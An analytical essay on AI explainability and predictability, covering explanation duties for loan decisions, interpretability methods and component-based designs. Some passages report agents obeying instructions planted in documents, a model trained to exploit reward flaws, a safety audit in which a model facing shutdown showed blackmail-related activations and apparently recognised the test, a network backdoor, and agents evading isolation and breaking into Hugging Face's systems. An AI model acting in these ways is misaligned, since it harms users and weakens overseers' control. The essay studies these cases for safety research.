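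Bank supervisors have also relaxed their expectations. In guidance issued in 2011, they asked banks to have independent experts check whether a model was conceptually sound, monitor it, and compare its predictions with what happened. The three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps these ideas but sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

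The agencies also accept that a bank may not be able to assess a complex model by examining its theory, and that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. Comparing a black box with another model can show whether its results are unusual, but the bank may learn nothing about how either model works.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. A bank that used only simple hand-written rules would have less to validate, which gives banks a small incentive to use this older type of design. The exclusion is probably just meant to spare banks from validating every piece of ordinary software.

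The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, supervisors' detailed advice on understanding models covers the systems banks understand best and omits large language models.

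### Did lenders change their models or add explanations?

There seems to be no count of how many US lenders chose a simpler or constrained model because of the duty and how many kept a complex model and added an explanation. Mortgage lenders report their reasons for refusal to the government, but those records don't show how the lender worked out the reasons, such as whether "debts too high" came from a scorecard or from an estimate of Shapley values.

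The nearest figures come from a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some method of explaining it, and Shapley values were among the most popular methods. Adding explanations is therefore common, but the survey covered insurers and investment firms as well as lenders, and many of their uses of AI had nothing to do with refusing credit.

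Even a good count would not show whether the duty to give reasons led lenders to choose simple models. Lenders had scorecards before they had the duty, and a bank might prefer a simple model because it is cheap to maintain or because its own managers want to understand it. The credit example does show that such a duty can last for half a century without forcing every lender to use the same type of model. The use of constrained models suggests that the duty can also encourage more predictable designs, which gives Russell's expectation some support, though there is less support for a return to components.

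A company can also avoid a duty to explain by changing how much its staff rely on the system. Colorado's new law covers automated systems that "materially influence" important decisions. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) describes the rules the state proposed in August 2026. A company would have to send a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome that gives the specific reasons and the roles of the system and any human reviewer. It might avoid this duty by keeping evidence that an employee used independent judgement. Some companies may find it easier to document an employee's judgement than to explain a model, though these records would be weak evidence if the employee approved whatever the system recommended.

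### Reasons from an agent that takes many steps

An explanation duty is hardest to apply to an agent, because the reason for a decision may lie many steps earlier. Suppose a lender uses an agent built on a language model to process loan applications. The agent reads an applicant's payslips, looks up her employer, asks for a missing document, works out her income and refuses the loan. Early on, it mistakes a fortnightly payslip for a monthly one, so it records less than half her real income. The explanation "income too low" accurately describes the last step but leaves out the mistake that caused the refusal.

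Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of research on agents, note that errors compound over a sequence of steps and that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. So the lender can't simply copy the agent's explanation for a refusal into a letter to the applicant. Agents may also treat text in the documents they read as instructions, which attackers can exploit. Syed and colleagues cite a test with 1,054 cases in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent using GPT-4, now an old model. If that happened to a loan agent, the true reason for a refusal might be a sentence on a web page, which no list of credit factors would include.

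Shapley values are harder to apply to an agent than to a credit model, because a credit model takes a fixed set of facts, while an agent chooses what to look at next. If the lender removes one step to measure its effect, the agent may act differently at every later step. It may also act differently each time it runs on the same application. The lender could still change one fact, such as the employer's name, rerun the whole process many times and report how often the decision changed. That would be slow and would only show the influence of facts that somebody thought to change.

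A log kept by the agent's software would help more. If it lists every document the agent opened, every figure it extracted and every tool it used, an employee can trace "income too low" back to the payslip. The employee still couldn't tell from the log why the model misread the date, but finding the wrong figure may be enough for the applicant.

Alternatively, the lender can use the agent only to collect the figures and have a scorecard make the decision. The lender can then state the reasons for a refusal exactly, because they come from the scorecard. An explanation duty gives lenders some reason to prefer this component-based design, since they would otherwise have to reconstruct the agent's reasons. But if the agent gives the scorecard the wrong income, the lender may tell an applicant that her income is too low when it isn't. Colorado's law deals with such errors more directly. According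 to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them and let them correct mistakes. An applicant can spot a wrong income figure without understanding how the agent works.

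## How much of a large model's behaviour can its developers explain today?

A log can't show why the language model inside the loan agent misread the payslip, because the cause is in the network's calculations. If developers could reliably explain those calculations, a rule requiring them to understand their systems would give them no reason to stop building large learned models.

Developers can currently explain only some of a large model's behaviour. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the post that introduced Anthropic's 2025 research on the subject, acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

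Current methods for explaining a model's behaviour are best at helping developers look for faults they already suspect. They can also explain some single outputs, but they are a long way from showing that a model has no serious faults.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network calculates a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what this list, *h*, represents.

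The simplest tool is a linear probe, which looks for one piece of information. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher labels a set of prompts as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records *h* for each. A standard statistical procedure then finds a weight for every number in *h*, so that

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

is above zero for harmful prompts and below zero for harmless ones. (The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant.) The researcher can then calculate the score of any new prompt. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The researcher also has to know in advance what to look for.

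A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a second network, and its purpose is to get round a difficulty with the units of the first, which typically respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have units. The autoencoder rewrites *h* as a sum of features:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *a* measures how strongly that pattern is present for the current token. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding *h* inaccurately and for using many features at once, so nearly every *a* is zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and label the feature, for example as "Texas".

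In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether such features help detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's models. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training set, and others only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

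The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on prompts similar to its training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The linear probe also did worse when applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of *h*, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

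The autoencoder did help the team spot a flaw in its data, which was that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended with a bracket. A detector could have relied on that difference. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods uncovered poor data about as well. After these and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though they kept autoencoders as one tool among several.

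The features may also not be the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Autoencoders may do better on real models, but nobody can check this directly because a real model's true features are unknown.

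### From Dallas to Austin

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how the model gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail, are an attempt to trace those steps for a single prompt. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They train a large set of features to imitate the parts of the network that process each token separately. These features resemble an autoencoder's, but they predict what those parts will output.
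2. They substitute the features for the parts they imitate. The result is a "replacement model" that is easier to read than the original.
3. They add a correction wherever the replacement model differs from the original on this prompt, so that both give the same output. They also hold fixed the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up. If *a*ₛ is the strength of feature *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of its connection to feature *t*, then

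   input to *t* = sum of *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ over all earlier features *s*

The corrections and the original tokens contribute to this sum in the same way. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers remove whatever has little effect on the output. They group and label the remaining features, then test the explanation by changing activations in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. In one example, the model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

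According to the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model likely to name a capital city. The Texas and capital features together activate features that promote the word "Austin", and both groups also promote it directly. Another path goes from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. So the model works out the intermediate step, Texas, without writing it down, but also relies on a more direct association between the two cities.

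The researchers then changed the activations to test whether the answer changed as the graph implied. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave a word that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

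This is a good explanation because it identifies the steps and correctly predicts what happens when somebody changes one of them. The steps look a little like components, but nobody designed them or defined an interface between them, and the researchers had to find them afterwards.

The mechanisms researchers find inside models are often untidy. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a way that an engineer writing an addition program would be unlikely to choose. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer, while others work out that a 6 and a 9 give a final digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues found that almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers.

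### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate doesn't mean that they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour.

The replacement model is one source of error. In a small test model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. The corrections make the outputs match on any particular prompt, but nobody can interpret them, and the two models may still work differently inside. When the researchers made the same change to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with every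 further layer.

Making a graph small enough for people to read leaves more out. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that interpretable parts accounted for all the important influences. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58.

An explanation of how a model handles one prompt does not necessarily apply to another. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines a much-studied task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The paper traces the steps the model takes on each prompt, in three language models, and finds that no single set of steps covers the task, because the steps change systematically with the structure of the sentence.

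For the loan agent, a graph might show how the model got from the payslip to the wrong income. But the method takes attention as given, so it couldn't explain why the model attended to one line of the payslip and not another, which might be what caused the error. The agent also writes many tokens while it processes an application, and each graph explains only one. A lender could perhaps use graphs to investigate a disputed refusal, but it couldn't promise every applicant an explanation.

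### Looking for a suspected fault

A developer that already suspects a fault can focus on the relevant features. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The flaws included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to answers with reminders to vote.

When a user asked this model for the top law schools, it listed them and then added unrelated advice. Of 50 continuations sampled from the end of the list, 42% included advice to call 911 and 56% included advice to vote. The researchers had already identified features connected with the flaws, and suppressing those features cut these rates to 6% and 0%.

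One of the model's faults had more than one cause. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features connected with its flaws contributed to this answer, but training had also created stronger, more direct links from recipes to chocolate. A developer that looked only at the features it already knew about would have missed most of the cause.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published a more general tool in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. The researchers make it by measuring how a small change in *h* would change the activations in the final layer. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

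*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

They can then multiply any *h* from that layer by *J* and apply the model's last step, which converts final activations into a probability for each token. Because of the averaging, the lens picks up words that *h* generally makes more likely, not just those that come next in one particular text.

In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens listed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven".

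In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it, to test whether changing the activations would change the answer. The part of a concept's representation that the lens can read makes up only about 6–7% of the variation in its activations. When the researchers swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remaining 93% or so did this in only 5%. Some connection with the model's answers was inevitable, since the lens measures effects on words, but the contrast is still striking.

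The lens has helped in safety audits of commercial models. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed words such as "leverage" and "scandal" while the model read about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" while it read about the shutdown. These words don't prove that the model intended blackmail, because anyone reading those emails might think of blackmail.

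The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as artificial. In one of their audits, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed activations of this kind, and the model then showed a harmful tendency that an ordinary test would have missed. The lens can therefore help identify models that behave better when they detect a test, although it isn't guaranteed to reveal every such model.

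Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *J-Space*, an article from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. This is useful but falls well short of an independent audit. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments are also a reason for caution, because their tools for reading internal activity did not improve forecasts overall.

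### Reading the model's written reasoning

Developers can also learn about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Anyone can read it without special tools, and it can cover a task with hundreds of steps, whereas an attribution graph covers one token. A developer can also use another program to monitor the reasoning as the model writes it and stop the task if, for example, the reasoning includes a plan to tamper with a test.

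A model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its answer. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had started from a target answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead to it. The written steps looked as if the model had worked forwards.

A model can also leave things out of its written reasoning. The silent arithmetic shows that it can do a short calculation without writing any of it down, but longer calculations may be harder to do silently. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a list of unrelated words, the lens picked up only about six of the words already read at any one point. The model also had difficulty doing a multi-step sum silently while processing something else. If silent reasoning is generally this limited, a model would probably have to write down much of a complicated plan, which would give a monitor a chance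 to catch it.

Developers can't count on this lasting, however. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable.

### Ruling out an unknown fault

It is much harder to show that a model has no serious fault. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite probably miss an important dangerous process, and that finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

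Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability *q* that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. If an audit would detect such a goal with probability *d*, and never raises a false alarm, then the probability that the goal exists after the audit finds nothing is

*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)]

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a particular fault, and an audit would detect that fault 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of the fault from 10% to about 7%. If the audit would detect it 99% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.1%. The value of a clean audit therefore depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows for a fault that nobody has thought of. Researchers can measure how often they find faults they have planted in a model, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

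Sparse autoencoders were attractive partly because they might reveal concepts that nobody had thought to label. A linear probe is of little use for this, because somebody has to choose which concept it detects. The autoencoders' failure to recover the known features in artificial data is therefore more worrying than their poor performance as detectors, since a developer can use a probe as a detector instead.

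The activity that the Jacobian lens reads never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations, and according to Anthropic's summary of the research, most of what a language model does doesn't involve this activity. In one test, a model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model could therefore use a fact without the lens revealing it, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised harmful behaviour might go unnoticed in the same way.

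*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites research suggesting that several explanations can be equally valid for the same behaviour. If one explanation were innocent and another were not, an auditor who stopped at the innocent one would approve a model that should have failed.

### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts, for example with attribution graphs. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that this is misguided, because large models are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to mechanisms that people can follow. If they are right, better tools won't solve the problem, because any explanation simple enough to understand would be inaccurate.

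Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people who work on the methods. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms are, even behind fairly simple answers. Smith and colleagues doubt that models have a definite set of "true concepts" to discover.

Interpretability research has also produced few practical results. Orgad and colleagues note that, in one comparison, changing the prompt or training the model further often steered its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained about a lack of practical value.

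The usual reply is that partial understanding is already useful. Smith and colleagues argue that developers don't need to find every true feature of a model to investigate a strange failure or detect deception, and that a decent approximation may be enough. Their probe, for example, detects harmful requests with little computation but doesn't explain how the model processes them. Orgad and colleagues add that even a partial insight can rule out a wrong theory about why a model fails.

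In their work on false answers, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends by default to treat a question as one it can't answer, and that features for familiar people or things suppress this tendency. In one case the model credited a researcher with a paper that other people had written, apparently because the researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress the default. This is far from a complete account of the model, but it gives developers a reason to test detailed questions about familiar people.

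The reply is a convincing reason to continue the research, but a less convincing one for a regulator to rely on the results. Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", in which a company presents a persuasive story that would not survive careful checking. For example, they cite evidence that SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, can be manipulated to credit harmless factors while the model bases its decisions on sensitive ones. They also say that mechanistic methods don't yet scale to the most advanced models. The work on Claude has weakened that objection, though a method can run on a large commercial model without explaining most of what the model does.

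Developers may be able to explain more in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo that supports interpretability research, cites an estimate from AI companies that reliable understanding could take 5–10 years. It suggests that US government agencies should meanwhile prefer to buy systems that are easier to interpret. It concedes that there is no settled way to rank systems by interpretability, and that standard measures may be premature.

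Under a law like the one Russell wants, developers could already search a large learned model for a listed fault and report what they found. To prove that the model will never behave in the forbidden way, they would need methods that miss almost nothing. Until they have them, they will have to get that assurance from something outside the model, such as a permission check, or from a different design.

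## Are systems built from components easier to predict?

Systems built from components are easier to predict if engineers can state exactly what each part must do, and if only a few parts have to get it right. Dividing a program into parts isn't enough. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, a program with millions of lines of code. People can read every line, but nobody knows how it all works or can foresee what a change will do. Anyone who changes a line has to run millions of tests, which takes days, and then deal with the thousands that fail. The story is second-hand and comes from an internet forum, but it is a reason not to rely too much on Russell's claim that engineers could usually foresee the effect of a design change.

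### Contracts between parts

Engineers can use composition by contract to derive the behaviour of a whole system from its parts. For each part, they write down a condition on its input and what the part must output if that condition holds. The contracts fit together if each part's required output meets the next part's input condition.

Suppose the lender whose agent misread a fortnightly payslip rebuilds the system in three parts. To keep the example simple, the scorecard uses only income.

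| Part | What it may assume | What it must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader (a language model) | The payslip is genuine and legible | The amount and pay period printed on it |
| Income calculator | The amount and pay period are correct | The correct monthly income |
| Scorecard | The monthly income is correct | The decision that the lender's rules require |

For a fortnightly payslip of €900, the calculator multiplies by 26 and divides by 12 to get €1,950 a month. A programmer can prove that the calculator and the scorecard meet their contracts for every input, but the lender can check the reader only by testing it. If the reader gets 1% of legible payslips wrong, at most 1% of the applicants who sent legible payslips get the wrong decision, and the lender knows that the reader caused those errors.

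The same reasoning works for a chain of *k* parts. Let *F*ᵢ be the event that part *i* would give a wrong output on a case even with a correct input. If none of these events happens, the first part delivers, so the second part's assumption holds and it delivers too, and so on to the end. The whole system can therefore fail only if at least one *F*ᵢ happens:

Pr(whole fails) ≤ Pr(*F*₁) + Pr(*F*₂) + … + Pr(*F*ₖ)

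If each part fails at most 1% of the time, the whole fails at most *k*% of the time. This holds whether or not the parts tend to fail together. The connection between their failures only affects how far the true rate is below the bound. If each part fails on exactly 1% of cases, and any failure spoils the result, the whole fails this often:

| Number of parts | No two parts fail on the same case | Parts fail independently | All parts fail on the same cases |
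|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |

With 100 parts that each fail 1% of the time, the upper bound on the chance that at least one fails is 100%, which is uninformative. If the parts fail independently, all 100 succeed only about 37% of the time.

By this reasoning, for a system of 100 equally reliable parts to fail at most 1% of the time, each part may fail at most once in 10,000 cases. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free trials per part, or three million in total. Showing that the assembled system fails at most 1% of the time takes only about 300. Contracts are therefore a poor way to reduce testing unless engineers can reuse the parts in many systems. They are much more useful when engineers can prove parts correct, because a proved part adds nothing to the bound on the system's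 failure rate. If 98 of the 100 parts are proved correct and the other two each fail 1% of the time, the system fails at most 2% of the time.

The failure rates also have to hold in the assembled system. If the lender tests the payslip reader on clean scans but applicants send photographs, the reader may fail more than 1% of the time. Similarly, one of AlphaGo's policy networks won more games than another when playing alone but made the search weaker. The number of calls matters too, because an agent that calls one part 100 times has as many chances to fail as a chain of 100 parts.

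### Designs that would make the parts understandable

Russell writes in *Written Testimony* that well-founded AI would start from logical or probabilistic statements with defined meanings, so that engineers could derive the whole system's properties from its parts.

Russell notes in a footnote that ChatGPT once asserted that "An elephant is bigger than a cat" and then that neither animal was bigger than the other. If a system stores its knowledge as logical statements, a program can detect this kind of contradiction. It couldn't detect a false statement that was consistent with all the others, so somebody would still have to check the facts.

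Russell's research group helped build a narrow system of this general kind, NET-VISA, which looks for earthquakes and nuclear tests in recordings from seismic stations around the world. It combines probability models of where events occur, how their waves travel through the Earth, and how likely each station is to pick them up. A seismologist can check each model on its own. The program uses the models to search for the set of events that best explains the recordings. The search is approximate, so it can miss the best explanation even if all the models are right.

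Nobody seems to have built a general-purpose version. In 2023 Russell told the Senate that general-purpose AI still needed several breakthroughs, including a consistent internal model of the world and a way to plan over long periods. He said researchers had some of the core ideas, but these did "not form an integrated whole". He also noted that few AI researchers worked on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification.

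Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that follow the steps of human reasoning, so that they would be good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". This would keep their abilities within a human range, which people have long experience of managing. The parts could still be neural networks. The company calls computation that nobody understands "Magic", and it wanted designers to minimise it and track where it was. It modelled this on the programming language Rust, where programmers must mark any code that lacks the usual guarantees about memory.

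Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes that engineers build systems "by component", train language models for specific tasks and use them sparingly, and keep a person in charge. They would not use end-to-end training to produce a system's overall behaviour. Conjecture said this would give users guarantees about what the system would do and why.

Neither document derives such a guarantee. Conjecture withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by two anonymous writers, calls the project incredibly ambitious, says the secrecy made it hard to evaluate, and suggests that the company at least show the details to a few trusted researchers. That would have been sensible, since a regulator couldn't accept a guarantee that nobody outside the company had checked.

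Making a system reason like a human also does little to limit what it can do. Someone could run thousands of copies, or run one copy much faster than a person thinks. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive at the time, accepted in an interview that making such a system superhuman would probably just mean changing some settings, and that it would then no longer be safe. The company also said the design would not prevent deliberate misuse.

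By December 2024 Conjecture had released some tools. Its *Tactics* page describes Tactics, a platform for writing programs that use language models, as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". Leahy and Alfour called CTAC, the accompanying programming language, an "early proof of concept", and made Cognitive Emulation the last of five phases. Their sample program prompts a language model for "a random fluffy mammal". A programmer could use a list of mammals to check that the answer is a mammal, but there is no such list for checking that it is fluffy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, apparently without having released a full Cognitive Emulation system.

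The roadmap also discusses Voyager, one of Conjecture's inspirations. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft by having GPT-4 write small programs, called skills, that later skills can reuse. People can read every skill to see what the system has learned. Some skills have clear functions, such as making a chest. Others are too specific, such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2"; a competent programmer would have written one skill for mining any amount of any ore. Leahy and Alfour warned that a system that keeps generating parts like these soon becomes too complicated to manage. They wanted people to review the code before it runs, while it runs and afterwards.

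Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a much looser arrangement, Comprehensive AI Services. It argues that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services would help develop new ones, but no single system would need to pursue long-term goals. The services could be black boxes, so any predictability would come mostly from their narrow tasks and from people controlling what passes between them.

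No organisation has built this as a whole, but by 2026 the AI industry looked somewhat similar, with agents, tools and models calling one another. One important difference is that a few general-purpose models now do most of the jobs. The agent that writes a program and the agent that reviews it may run on the same model and miss the same errors. Often only an instruction in the prompt limits an agent to its task.

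### Recognising a pedestrian

Composition by contract depends on somebody being able to write the contracts, and for some parts nobody can.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. If its braking module takes half a second to react and then slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, the car stops in about 21 metres. An engineer can prove that, under these conditions, the car will stop before reaching any stationary obstacle that the detector reports from more than 21 metres away.

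The detector's contract would have to be something like "report every pedestrian in the camera image". Nobody can define in pixels which images contain a pedestrian. A child in a dragon costume and someone half hidden behind a parked van both count, but a life-size photograph on the side of a bus does not. Engineers can therefore only test the detector, and the proof about the braking module, though correct, is useful only to the extent that the detector is reliable.

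They can sometimes prove a narrower property, that no small change to the pixels of a given image will alter the detector's answer. This matters because, as Russell pointed out in his testimony, attackers can make standard image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by invisibly changing a few pixels. But the proof doesn't show that the original answer was right.

Alternatively, engineers can replace the concept of a pedestrian with something they can measure, such as any object more than 50 cm tall in the car's path. A laser scanner can come much closer to meeting that contract. The car would also brake for empty cardboard boxes, so the engineers would give up some performance to make the car more predictable.

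### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system. Accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers required. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, sensors in the legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the landing software treated this as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Such signals were normal for the sensors, and the software met its written requirements.

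The loss of the lander is actually a reason to write contracts, because the two parts did not fit together. The software treated a signal as proof of touchdown, but the sensors' designers had never guaranteed this, and anyone comparing two complete contracts would have noticed. However, the method works only if somebody remembers to include the false signal in the contract. Parts can also affect each other in ways that bypass their interfaces, for example by overheating a neighbour or using up memory that another program needs.

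Even engineers who prove their software correct run into this problem. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, examined three systems with mathematical proofs of their core parts and found 16 bugs. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between the proved code and ordinary code. The proofs had removed many of the faults inside the parts, so the boundaries were the obvious place to look for remaining faults.

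Language models make the boundaries between components harder to control. The payslip reader has a narrow interface, because it can pass on only an amount and a pay period. At worst, an instruction hidden in a payslip can give the rest of the system a wrong figure. If the reader instead wrote a paragraph for a second language model, it could pass on the hidden instruction, and the second model might follow it.

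Testing a model on its own can also miss faults. Russell cites research showing that a company that trains a network for a customer can insert an undetectable backdoor. The network behaves normally until it receives a specially designed input, and then gives whatever output the company wants. The lender's 1% failure rate for ordinary payslips would not cover such an input.

### The Hugging Face incident

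In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, although the test set-up should have kept them apart. More than half of them joined the attack, though nobody had planned for them to cooperate. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

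These agents were not components in Russell's sense, because nobody had given each one a separate function or defined what should pass between them. The incident is therefore not evidence against well-founded AI, but it does show how much can depend on a single assumption, here that the agents were isolated. A group of 1,200 agents contains 719,400 pairs, and one shared place to leave messages can connect all of them. Testing a single agent would have done little to help OpenAI predict what that agent would do after reading messages from hundreds of others.

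The incident is more of a problem for Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler argued that designers could prevent AI systems from colluding, partly by making the systems different and controlling the information they share. OpenAI's agents found a way to share information without permission, though they were probably much more alike than the systems Drexler had in mind. Meeting his conditions might still prevent collusion, but isolating many capable agents is evidently difficult.

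### An opaque proposer and a simple checker

Designers can avoid many of these difficulties by making one part responsible for safety. An opaque model proposes an output, and a simple program accepts or rejects it. The email agent's permission check works this way. Only the checker has to meet its contract, so the sum of failure rates includes only the checker's, however complicated the model is.

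The design is practical because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can check 83 × 97 in seconds.

Mathematical proofs are the best example. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a person or an AI model sets out every step in formal notation. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody had to understand how its network found the proofs, and the network's failed attempts wasted only computing time.

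Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses the question somebody meant to ask. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean's notation by hand. If they had made a mistake, Lean might have accepted a valid proof of the wrong statement. The kernel might also contain a bug that a capable model could find and exploit, though this is less of a concern because programmers have written independent checkers for Lean proofs.

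Developers can also prove mathematically that parts of a program are correct. In 2011 a team at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to test compilers, the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. They also tested a compiler called CompCert, part of which its developers had proved correct, and found no case of that part producing wrong code in about six years of computing time.

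Such proofs have taken too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, is about 200,000 lines long, for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Large learned models may greatly reduce this work, because a model can write the proof and a checker will catch its mistakes. So a developer could use a black-box model to produce a component that is fully predictable in some respect.

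For many other tasks there is only a partial checker, or none:

| What the model proposes | What a simple program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| A computer program with a proof | Whether the program meets its specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| A hospital rota | Rest periods, and that nobody works two shifts at once | Whether a ward's staff work well together |
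| A legal argument | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is sound |
| Medical advice | Whether a dose is below a fixed maximum | Whether the treatment is right for the patient |
| A newspaper article | Its length and spelling | Whether it is true and fair |

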